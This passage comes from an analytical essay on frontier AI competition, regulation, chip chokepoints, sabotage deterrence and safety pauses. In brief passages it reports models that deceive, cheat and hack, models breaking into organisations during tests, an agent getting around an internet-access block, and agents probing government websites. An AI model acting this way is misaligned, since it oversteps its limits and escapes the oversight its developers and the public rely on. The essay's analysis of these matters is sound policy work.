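Ideas also spread through people. Researchers talk to one another and change employers, and spies can steal what remains secret. Even knowing that something is possible can help a follower decide where to direct its effort. But the leader can use many of the same methods to learn from followers. It can read their papers and hire their staff, usually at higher pay.

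Computing power favours the leader. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower manage with several times less computing power, but that copying and cleverness together are unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage. Even a follower that understood the leader's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working during that time. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a known leader also attracts talent and investment, gets more data from its many users, and can lobby for regulations that keep competitors out.

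A leader can also keep its best model to itself. That slows distillation, because followers can't collect answers from a model they can't use. It also hides the lead from anyone who measures only released models. scaling01 notes that some Anthropic employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Even after the announcement, Anthropic limited access to selected partners. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. Governments can restrict access further by barring foreign customers. Open-weight developers sometimes delay access too. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed releasing the parameters of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of hacking, though only by about two weeks.

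AI that does AI research could matter more than any of this. A company with the best model and the most computers can run more artificial researchers than its rivals, and their discoveries improve the next model. Epoch AI thinks the effect is still small but will probably become important within a few years. The leader's advantage depends heavily on keeping its models to itself, because if it sells each new model, a follower can use the same artificial researchers without paying to develop them.

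### What a lag of four months amounts to

One common measure of ability is the length of task a model can do, meaning the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. scaling01 puts the doubling time for software tasks at about four months. If a follower is always four months behind, it can always do tasks half as long as the leader can. More generally:

leader's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

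Suppose the leader can now do 16-hour tasks, or two working days.

| Months from now | Leader | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 4 | 32 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 64 hours | 64 hours |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 512 hours | 512 hours |

The lag and the ratio never change, but the difference grows from one working day to about three working months. This is the arithmetic behind Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway. The ratio can also grow. If the lag is eight months, as the private tests suggest, the leader can do tasks four times as long. The ratio would also be four if the lag stayed at four months while AI research by AI cut the doubling time to two months. Progress in hacking seems to be slower. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes work by Lyptus Research,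 which found a doubling time of 5.7 months and an equal lag for open models, again giving a ratio of two.

Whether the growing difference matters depends on the repair. If patching a company's network takes 40 hours of expert work, a follower that can do 64-hour tasks is good enough, however far ahead the leader is. But the follower may struggle to check a program that would have taken a person 1,000 hours to write. It could still help, because a model completes some tasks longer than its rated length, and people can split a long task into parts. The delay is harder to avoid, since a defence that needs the leader's present ability would still arrive at least four months late.

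### Followers with the same faults

A follower that copies the leader may also copy its mistakes. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's answers, and the procedure does not separate the original model's skills from its flaws. Developers that do not copy one another's models still tend to use similar training methods, so MIRI would not rely on a trailing developer's AI for help.

Followers are less able to correct a leader's mistakes when they make the same ones. Suppose a leader has three followers, each with a 70 per cent chance of spotting a given fault. If their chances are independent, all three will miss it about 3 per cent of the time (0.3³). Now suppose that 30 per cent of faults come from something that all the developers do and none of them recognises as dangerous. The chance that everybody misses a fault rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.03, or about 32 per cent. Having ten followers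 instead of three would lower it only to about 30 per cent. Past a certain point, adding a follower that works differently helps more than adding another similar one.

Defenders of the view can reply that developers with similar technology behave differently. In CAISI's tests of safeguards, GLM-5.2 never refused to help build an attack in ten trials, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But in this case the follower had weaker safeguards than the leaders, which would do little to help repair the leaders' mistakes.

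A better reply is that developers can detect a fault even when their own models share it. Engineers at one company may notice deception in their model first, and once they publish what they found, everyone else knows what to look for. Drexler's answer to shared faults is to give the systems that check different designs, data and tasks from the systems they inspect. That might work, but copying the leader is one of the easiest ways to stay close in a race, so a follower that deliberately uses other methods will probably fall further behind. Competition therefore tends to make close followers resemble the leader, while the view needs them to be independent of it.

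### When attack is easier than defence

In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) grants that people have usually dealt well with new technologies by fixing problems as they appeared. He thinks that for every invention like asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. But he sees no reason why each new weapon should come with an equally good defence. A superintelligence, even an obedient one, might help a small group design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A second superintelligence, used for defence, might design a vaccine within days, but people would still have to manufacture it and vaccinate billions.

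Even in software, where defenders can send a repair to everyone at once, the repair can help attackers. The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code for some security fixes before the update reaches users, and anyone who reads a fix can work out which hole it closes. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with an open-weight model can therefore attack users in the days between the publication of a fix and the update. Firefox's developers could shorten that interval or keep a fix private until the update is ready, but keeping fixes private would reduce the outside scrutiny that advocates of open software value.

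Open-weight models give more people the means to correct a leader's mistake, but they can also make one developer's bad decision irreversible. AISI stresses that nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it, and that users can remove its safeguards.

AISI sees the lag as useful because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models several months to prepare before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. This is in tension with the case for close followers. A bystander who needs a tool to defend itself wants open-weight models to be as good as possible, while a bank that is still patching its systems wants them to stay behind for a while. Early access for defenders would help both, provided that the developer doesn't reserve it for its largest customers. Buterin's proposal avoids the conflict where it applies, because clean indoor air protects people against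 a new virus no matter who designed the virus, and nobody needs to know which developer is ahead.

### More developers, more mistakes

MIRI regards each laggard as one more developer that could cause a catastrophe. People who favour having several developers can answer that the others may repair the damage before it becomes a catastrophe. Suppose six developers each have a 5 per cent chance of making a serious mistake. To be as safe as a single developer with the same 5 per cent chance and nobody to repair its mistakes, they would have to repair about 83 per cent of one another's mistakes. If racing raised each of the six developers' chance of a mistake to 10 per cent, they would have to repair more than 91 per cent to match the single developer's 5 per cent risk.

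Those figures are plausible for mistakes like July's break-in, which people contained with ordinary tools. For an irrecoverable mistake, the success rate is zero by definition, so each additional developer only adds risk. More projects also mean more places where a thief could steal a dangerous model, although Forethought notes that one very large project would attract more determined thieves.

Forethought argues that merging projects would not necessarily end the race, because teams inside a single project could still compete and a merger in the West might lead China to speed up. Governments could also regulate several developers so that none gains by cutting corners. Competition sometimes improves safety, for instance when companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Forethought admits that nobody knows whether this effect is stronger than the pressure to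 hurry.

The best number of developers therefore depends on which mistake one fears most. If the main fear is an AI system that nobody can stop, followers add risk and offer little help. But they may be the best protection available against a leader that uses obedient AI to gain lasting power over everyone else, because the leader will not correct what it does not consider a mistake. Followers can provide this protection without matching the leader, as long as they are too strong for it to ignore and too independent for it to buy.

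## The view that weaker states and firms can force a correction

A state with no AI developer of its own can still be too strong for the leader to ignore. It may have customers the leader wants to keep, make a part the leader can't replace, or have a large army. People who hold this view think such leverage matters more than technical skill, because the leader usually has the skill to correct its own mistake but may lack a reason to do so at once.

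A leader that cares only about money should give in to a threat if:

chance that the state acts × leader's loss if it does > leader's cost of making the correction

Suppose a correction would cost the leader $10 billion and losing a weaker state's market would cost it $25 billion. If the leader sees a 30 per cent chance that the state will close its market, it expects to lose $7.5 billion by refusing, so it refuses. At 50 per cent, the expected loss is $12.5 billion, and it gives in. The leader will also consider whether the state can bear closing its market, since the state's hospitals and businesses would lose a tool they rely on. The threat may persuade a company to reverse a bad decision, but it won't work on an AI system that has escaped or a ruler who no longer needs customers or suppliers.

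### Market access and law

Most governments that regulate AI face models built elsewhere by companies they "cannot license or tax", as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) put it in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. These governments can still set conditions for selling on their territory, and the European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

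The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the EU to be ready to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

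By early December the office had only asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. Some were about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

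On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), which credits Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI could expect investigations by the European Commission. That was 144 days after the July break-in at Hugging Face ended, although the Commission's AI Office had no power to act for the first 20 of those days.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers such a case. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market, and OpenAI's models were in an internal test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market. Even if the courts agree, the EU could act on a secret model only after it had affected people outside.

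The EU's record with social media suggests that a full case would take years. The Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act, its law for large online platforms, since April 2023. It has made 20 preliminary findings of a breach but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. *Meta faces fines* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a wide-ranging investigation of Meta in April 2024 and presented its preliminary findings on fraudulent advertisements on 3 December 2026, 32 months later. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it would grow 256-fold in that time. The Commission replies that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants improvements more than fines. It recently closed another case against Meta after the company promised to make it easier to report illegal content.

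A leader might also comply only on paper. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that the EU's data-protection law changed how companies behaved worldwide because they had to rebuild their systems to comply, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. An AI company, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and write more documents for Europe. Schwab and colleagues contrast this with an earlier argument by Iradukunda (2025) that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to vary between markets. That seems right for a model the company wants to sell in Europe, but the company can also keep its best model out of Europe or use it only internally.

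Law is better at preventing a mistake from being repeated. Earlier in 2026, Grok, the chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company, produced nude images of people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* links the resulting outrage to an EU ban on AI systems that make such images. The ban has applied since 2 December, too late to protect the people in the first images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* puts the maximum fine for a company at €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

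### What twenty governments have enacted

Schwab and colleagues examined whether other governments have similar powers. They chose 20 "AI middle powers", their term for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. The sample includes the EU itself, Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. From 8 June to 30 July 2026, they searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose AI. They recorded a rule as missing only after completing a fixed search procedure, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

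They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, are binding and in force, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

| Subject of the rules | Finding |
|---|---|
| Assessing large-scale risks | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority |
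| Testing models and checking claims | 136 provisions, 6 of them in binding law |
| Prohibitions | 127 prohibitions, of which 56 per cent do not say who should notice a breach |
| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions, of which 3 set both a deadline and a penalty |

Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about how many governments require developers to test their models. They list only the EU in their abstract but add South Korea in their detailed findings. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's, and a model must meet two other conditions.

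Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the models companies choose to submit and cannot require changes. This supports the claim that authority is scarcer than expertise, and it shows that most governments have not given themselves the leverage this view relies on.

No jurisdiction has a body that combines incident reports from different developers. If the same fault caused minor harm through five companies' models, each company would report at most its own part, and possibly none would have to report anything. Virkkunen's complaint that Brussels lacks an overall picture suggests this problem is real.

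The survey covers the text of the rules, not how people respond to them, so it probably understates the force of some. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores its central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. The survey also leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have stronger, unpublished powers. Schwab and colleagues chose the 20 jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages may not hold for other countries.

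Existing regulators may offer the quickest legal leverage. A financial supervisor could probably get banks to stop using a faulty model within days, because it already knows them and can punish them. But it has no power over anyone else, and its reporting rules may not cover a failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

A chokepoint is a part of a supply chain that few actors control and others cannot quickly replace. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies dominate each stage of making them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. Two South Korean companies,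 SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals used in chipmaking.

Any of these governments could threaten to refuse export licences until the leader corrected its mistake. The threat would work slowly, because it affects only the chips a developer has yet to receive. Suppose a leader has 100 units of computing power and adds 5 a month. If deliveries of finished chips stop, it will have 100 units after a year instead of 160. That would seriously handicap its next model, but it could keep running its existing, faulty one. If the Netherlands withheld only lithography machines, existing factories would go on making chips, and the leader might notice little for a year or more.

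The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. That has held back Chinese chipmakers for years, yet the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the American ones. The same chokepoint would be difficult to use against the United States, since the Dutch acted under American pressure. ASML's machines also contain important American parts, which Washington could withhold in retaliation.

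Taiwan would risk even more. It relies on American weapons and support against China, and Schwab and colleagues note that its chip industry has a higher market value than that of any other jurisdiction they studied. A government may not seem credible when it threatens its main protector and puts its own largest industry at risk.

A chokepoint also weakens with use. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and displays. South Korean companies found other suppliers and expanded production at home, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. The most advanced lithography machines would be much harder to replace than those materials, but any threat to withhold them gives the leader a reason to pay for an alternative. A government might therefore do better to delay deliveries until the leader meets a specific, limited demand, such as letting inspectors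 examine a faulty model, than to threaten to stop them altogether.

### Threats to disable a rival's project

The strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call mutual assured AI malfunction is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none will try. A rival with weaker AI can still make the threat if it can find the project and damage it.

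The strategy has three premises. The first is that rivals can see a dangerous project in time. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell what the models inside can do. Better algorithms can also make AI more capable without any new buildings. A rival could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

The second premise is that damage would stop the project for long enough to matter. A data centre is easy to damage and slow to rebuild. But the developer may have copies of the model elsewhere, and fear of sabotage would encourage it to spread out its computers and keep more secrets. This could make it harder for rivals to see the project, which they must be able to do for the threat to work.

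The premise that escalation will stay limited is the most dangerous one to get wrong. The attacked state might treat sabotage as an act of war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that a government fearing for its country's survival might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival's AI. Analysts disagree widely about how likely such preventive attacks are. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and Burdette and colleagues (2025) at the low one. A government might also blame a rival state for a private company's project. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go program as a sign of American state power.

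Other critics doubt that AI will ever give a state such dominance. To achieve it, a state would have to reduce the harm from its victims' retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept. According to several studies cited by Patell and Guest, this would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. If these critics are right, states could go to war to prevent dominance that no state would have achieved.

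Patell and Guest think the United States should consider reassuring its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. A rival may be unsure whether decisive dominance is possible, whether the United States is on course to achieve it, and whether the United States would then use it against the rival. For example, a rival that puts these chances at 50, 50 and 40 per cent, each given the one before, faces a 10 per cent overall chance of being dominated. If an attack would work but would harm the rival 8 per cent as much as being dominated, attacking seems worthwhile. If the United States can lower the rival's estimate of the last chance to 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to 5 per cent and the rival holds back.

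There are also reasons to doubt American reassurances. Breaking a promise might harm the United States today but not once it has overwhelming power, and a later president might have different aims. Patell and Guest admit that promises would be hard to believe if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain such power. If that were less certain, they think even partial reassurance could prevent a war.

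Threats of sabotage are of little use to most weaker actors, because only a few states could carry them out, and only a state with nuclear weapons or powerful allies could expect to survive the retaliation. Threats are also a poor remedy for accidents. Damaging a data centre does not bring back a system that has already escaped from it, and attacking a developer that is trying to contain its own system could make matters worse.

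### Coalitions and a treaty

Several states together can make threats that none of them could sustain alone. If ten states each provide 3 per cent of the leader's revenue, the leader can ignore a threat by any one of them to close its market, but would struggle to ignore all ten. But each state would prefer the others to close their markets while it keeps using the model. The leader can exploit this by offering better terms to the first state to leave the coalition.

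Middle powers have begun to propose joint action. Canada has suggested an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to back it. According to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, Hungary wants independent evaluators to be compulsory inside leading AI laboratories. The EU is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk reports that the EU hopes the Democrats' victory in both chambers of the US Congress in November will help.

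According to Schwab and colleagues, the British policy institute Chatham House argues that cooperation will remain blocked as long as private companies hold the information about what their models can do, rival powers refuse binding commitments and international bodies can't enforce anything. It expects this to change only after a cross-border AI crisis. If so, a coalition would form too late to correct the first serious mistake and could help only with later ones. The analyst Anton Leicht goes further and argues that middle powers should stop trying to restrain development abroad and instead regulate how people use AI in their own countries, as most of the rules in the survey already do.

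The most ambitious plan is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that would stop development until people can do it safely, which might take decades. It would ban training above an upper threshold and require approval and monitoring above a lower one. The upper threshold is much stricter than those in existing law.

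| Rule | Threshold (total calculations in training) |
|---|---|
| Draft treaty: approval and monitoring | 10²² |
| Draft treaty: ban | 10²⁴ |
| AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| South Korea: one of three conditions for its special duties | 10²⁶ |

Some models already released would be over the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train.

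Since the parties would not trust one another, the treaty relies on tracking chips. Governments would find existing chips through company reports, intelligence, electricity use and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If each H100 did about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one, above which training is banned. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule quite easily, but could not quickly train a banned model.

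Better algorithms are a harder problem, because developers can use them to train a more capable model with the same number of calculations. The treaty would therefore also restrict some research, but compliance with those limits is much harder to verify than the location of chips. Inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues also admit that inspections could leak secrets, that the treaty could create openings for authoritarian control, and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

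The treaty would not let weaker states overrule the leader. The United States and China would run it together, though other states with leverage over AI development might join them. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years unless it covered everyone else. Weaker states could therefore make a pause last longer, but only if the two leading powers wanted one first.

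### Which of these act in time

A correction has to take effect before the harm becomes irreversible. The table gives rough estimates of how long each method of correction would take once a government had noticed a mistake and traced its source.

| Means | Time to take effect | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Telling local companies to stop using a model | Days, if a regulator already has the power | Limits the harm in one country |
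| EU investigation ending in a fine or withdrawal | Months to years | Changes later conduct |
| Withholding finished chips | Months | Slows the next model |
| Withholding chipmaking machines | A year or more | Slows later generations of chips |
| Sabotage | Possibly days, if prepared in advance | Delays a project but may start a war |
| New international agreement | Years | Prevents later mistakes |

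If the harm becomes irreversible after 14 days, only an order from an existing regulator or an act of sabotage is likely to come soon enough. The order would not apply to a model that the developer runs in its own country, and few states could attempt sabotage or survive the consequences.

The slower means can still deter. A company that expects a large fine may delay a risky release, and then the length of the investigation matters less. Deterrence works best on the leader's deliberate decisions, such as selling a model or refusing to admit inspectors. It works less well on accidents because they aren't deliberate, though the prospect of a penalty can make a developer take more precautions. Deterrence fails if the leader expects to be powerful enough to ignore the penalty by the time it arrives.

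Governments could speed up legal action by deciding in advance what would trigger a temporary suspension of sales. India already requires organisations to report some cyber incidents within six hours, and recent guidance includes attacks that use AI. A regulator could attach a similar deadline to a developer's licence to sell, so that sales stopped automatically if the developer did not explain an incident in time. Some suspensions would be unnecessary, and hospitals or businesses might lose a service as a result. Such a rule is therefore easier to justify where customers can switch quickly to another model.

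A suspension abroad cannot stop a model that the leader uses only in its own data centres. The leader's home government can usually order the leader to stop using such a model, without sabotage or a long wait for chips to run short. Outsiders may therefore have to put most of their effort into persuading that government, as campaigners against nuclear tests did when they could not stop the tests themselves.

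## The view that a careful leader with a long lead is the best safeguard

If outsiders can seldom stop the leader in time, who leads and by how much matters a great deal. Some people conclude that the best protection against a serious mistake is a careful developer far enough ahead to stop and look for its own mistakes.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". If the United States were well ahead of China, it could give up part of its lead to do extra work on alignment while AI was rapidly improving itself. It could also use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

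Holden Karnofsky, in *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022), compares AI developers to people racing across a minefield where anyone who steps on a mine hurts everybody. A cautious developer has to go slowly enough to avoid the mines but fast enough to stay ahead of the incautious ones. Once the cautious developer has AI that is safe and powerful, it can use that AI to protect people from the systems that less careful developers build.

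A leader is well placed to correct its own mistakes. It has the logs, the model's parameters and the engineers who trained the model, and it can halt a training run within minutes. So it may be able to trace a mistake and act on it very quickly, if it wants to. But a developer only weeks ahead of its rivals may feel that it can't act without losing its lead.

Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those faults. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, but he does not want China to overtake the United States in the meantime.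 He supports limits on chip exports to China and stronger protection against the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

### How a leader spends its lead

A leader that stops to work on safety while its rivals carry on loses ground:

lead left = lead at the start − delay caused by the safety work

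Suppose the leader is 6 months ahead and stops for 4 months of safety work. It resumes with a 2-month lead and still reaches the next dangerous level of capability first. Now suppose the leader misjudged its lead, which was only 3 months. The rival catches up when a quarter of the safety work remains, and is a month ahead by the time the leader finishes. If the rival is reckless, the leader's pause has delayed the next dangerous level by 3 months but has also put the less careful developer in front. If the leader noticed its error after 3 months, it could still go first, but only by leaving the safety work unfinished.

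An error of that size is realistic. The two estimates of Kimi K3's lag behind the leader were five months and nearly nine months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lag of the best Chinese models at "several months or more", which is too vague to plan a pause around.

How long a leader can stop without being overtaken depends on its lead over the nearest rival that won't stop. Amodei (2026) returned to this subject in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports his estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that China is generally 6 to 12 months behind them. A company that is 9 months ahead of China but 2 months ahead of another American company can stop for only 2 months by itself. If the American companies stopped together, they could stop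 for most of the 9 months. This is a good reason for Amodei's proposal that companies in democracies coordinate, though he warns that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

A leader also has to choose when to spend its lead. Aschenbrenner would spend it while AI was improving itself, when researchers could study the most relevant systems. But Kokotajlo's formula implies that by then, tenfold faster progress could have cut a 6-month lead to about 18 days. The leader could prevent this by keeping its new discoveries secret, but then outsiders would know less about what it was doing.

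### What the leading developers did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment for cases in which it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The change is consistent with the argument that a leader should use its lead to slow down for safety, because a developer without a lead would fall behind if it paused. But it means the commitment no longer applies in a close race, when developers have the most reason to neglect safety.

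OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work later that year. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that the July break-in at Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development. According to the companies' announcements, several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

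| Developer and month | What it paused | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its newest models for release | Break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Break-in at Hugging Face | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
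| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent got around a block on internet access | Until OpenAI was confident in added safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Main training of its next frontier model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

The August and September pauses followed failures, so they show only that leaders will sometimes stop after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence for the view, because the company apparently stopped as a precaution. The six-week delay equals about a quarter of a 6-month lead and nearly half of a 3-month one. Mathur reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports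 that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Anthropic announced two new models on 9 November. Its rivals continued too. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan and hostile account, counts four frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

Outsiders could check very little of this. METR and Redwood Research had studied only the July break-in, not whether OpenAI stopped training afterward. People outside the company could not be sure what caused the September pause. OpenAI's report described an agent that got past an internet filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also disclosed its delay in the prospectus for its sale of shares,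 an unusual safeguard because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. But the prospectus described the delay as protection against theft of the model, which gives no evidence of whether the alignment work succeeded.

### Whether a lead buys enough time

Anthropic is also experimenting with a waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait, initially for 60 to 90 days.

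Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of models before it can no longer stop its AI, and that nobody makes progress during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days. On the same assumptions, the legal waiting period would add 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The real gain would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

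No company's lead seems long enough by Amodei's own figures. He wants an extra year or two, but American companies are a few months apart, and even the gap with China is at most about a year. A careful leader would therefore need its competitors to slow down with it.

*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further and argues that a careful leader would not help at all. The operators at Chernobyl neglected a safety manual for a reactor that scientists understood. AI developers have no comparable manual, so good intentions would not make their superintelligence safe. This objection depends on how long alignment would take to solve. MIRI's draft treaty allows for decades, and if alignment does take that long, a lead of months would achieve almost nothing. But a short lead could be very valuable if a few more months would be enough to find a fault in a particular model.

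Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop developing AI even if its competitors continue. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Supporters of this policy, including Buterin, call it stopping unilaterally and raising awareness. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it. Stopping can't directly delay AI by more than the leader's lead. If Anthropic is 3 months ahead and stops for good, another company will reach the same point 3 months later. Any further benefit has to come from raising awareness, for example if seeing a rich company give up its business persuaded a government to stop the others. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

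### Whether a leader can judge its own case

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A slower race might suit the company in front. A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker made nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic had fallen behind schedule and wanted competitors to wait for it. Suspicions about motives can conflict, so it is more useful to ask what would happen if the leader judged wrongly.

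In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would discover that it could not build AI safely, or why it would then stop. Some of Anthropic's own researchers are worried, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science. Axios quotes him as saying that the company is trying its best but does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. When employees can say such things in public and keep their jobs, outsiders learn something about the leader's judgement but still can't overrule it.

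Amodei's answer is outside scrutiny. In September he committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access like that of an employee, so that they could see how it trains its models and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

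thezvi thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Freedom Bunker reports that when METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Evaluators often need to see the same secrets that give a company its lead, so their access probably gets worse as the lead becomes more valuable.

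A wide gap also weakens the checks that don't depend on the leader's permission. If the leader is 6 months ahead, its closest rival may have to wait 6 months for technology similar enough to reproduce a new kind of fault. Evaluators inside the company could use the leader's models to look for such faults, but they would be working alone, whereas a narrower gap would let several competitors look independently.

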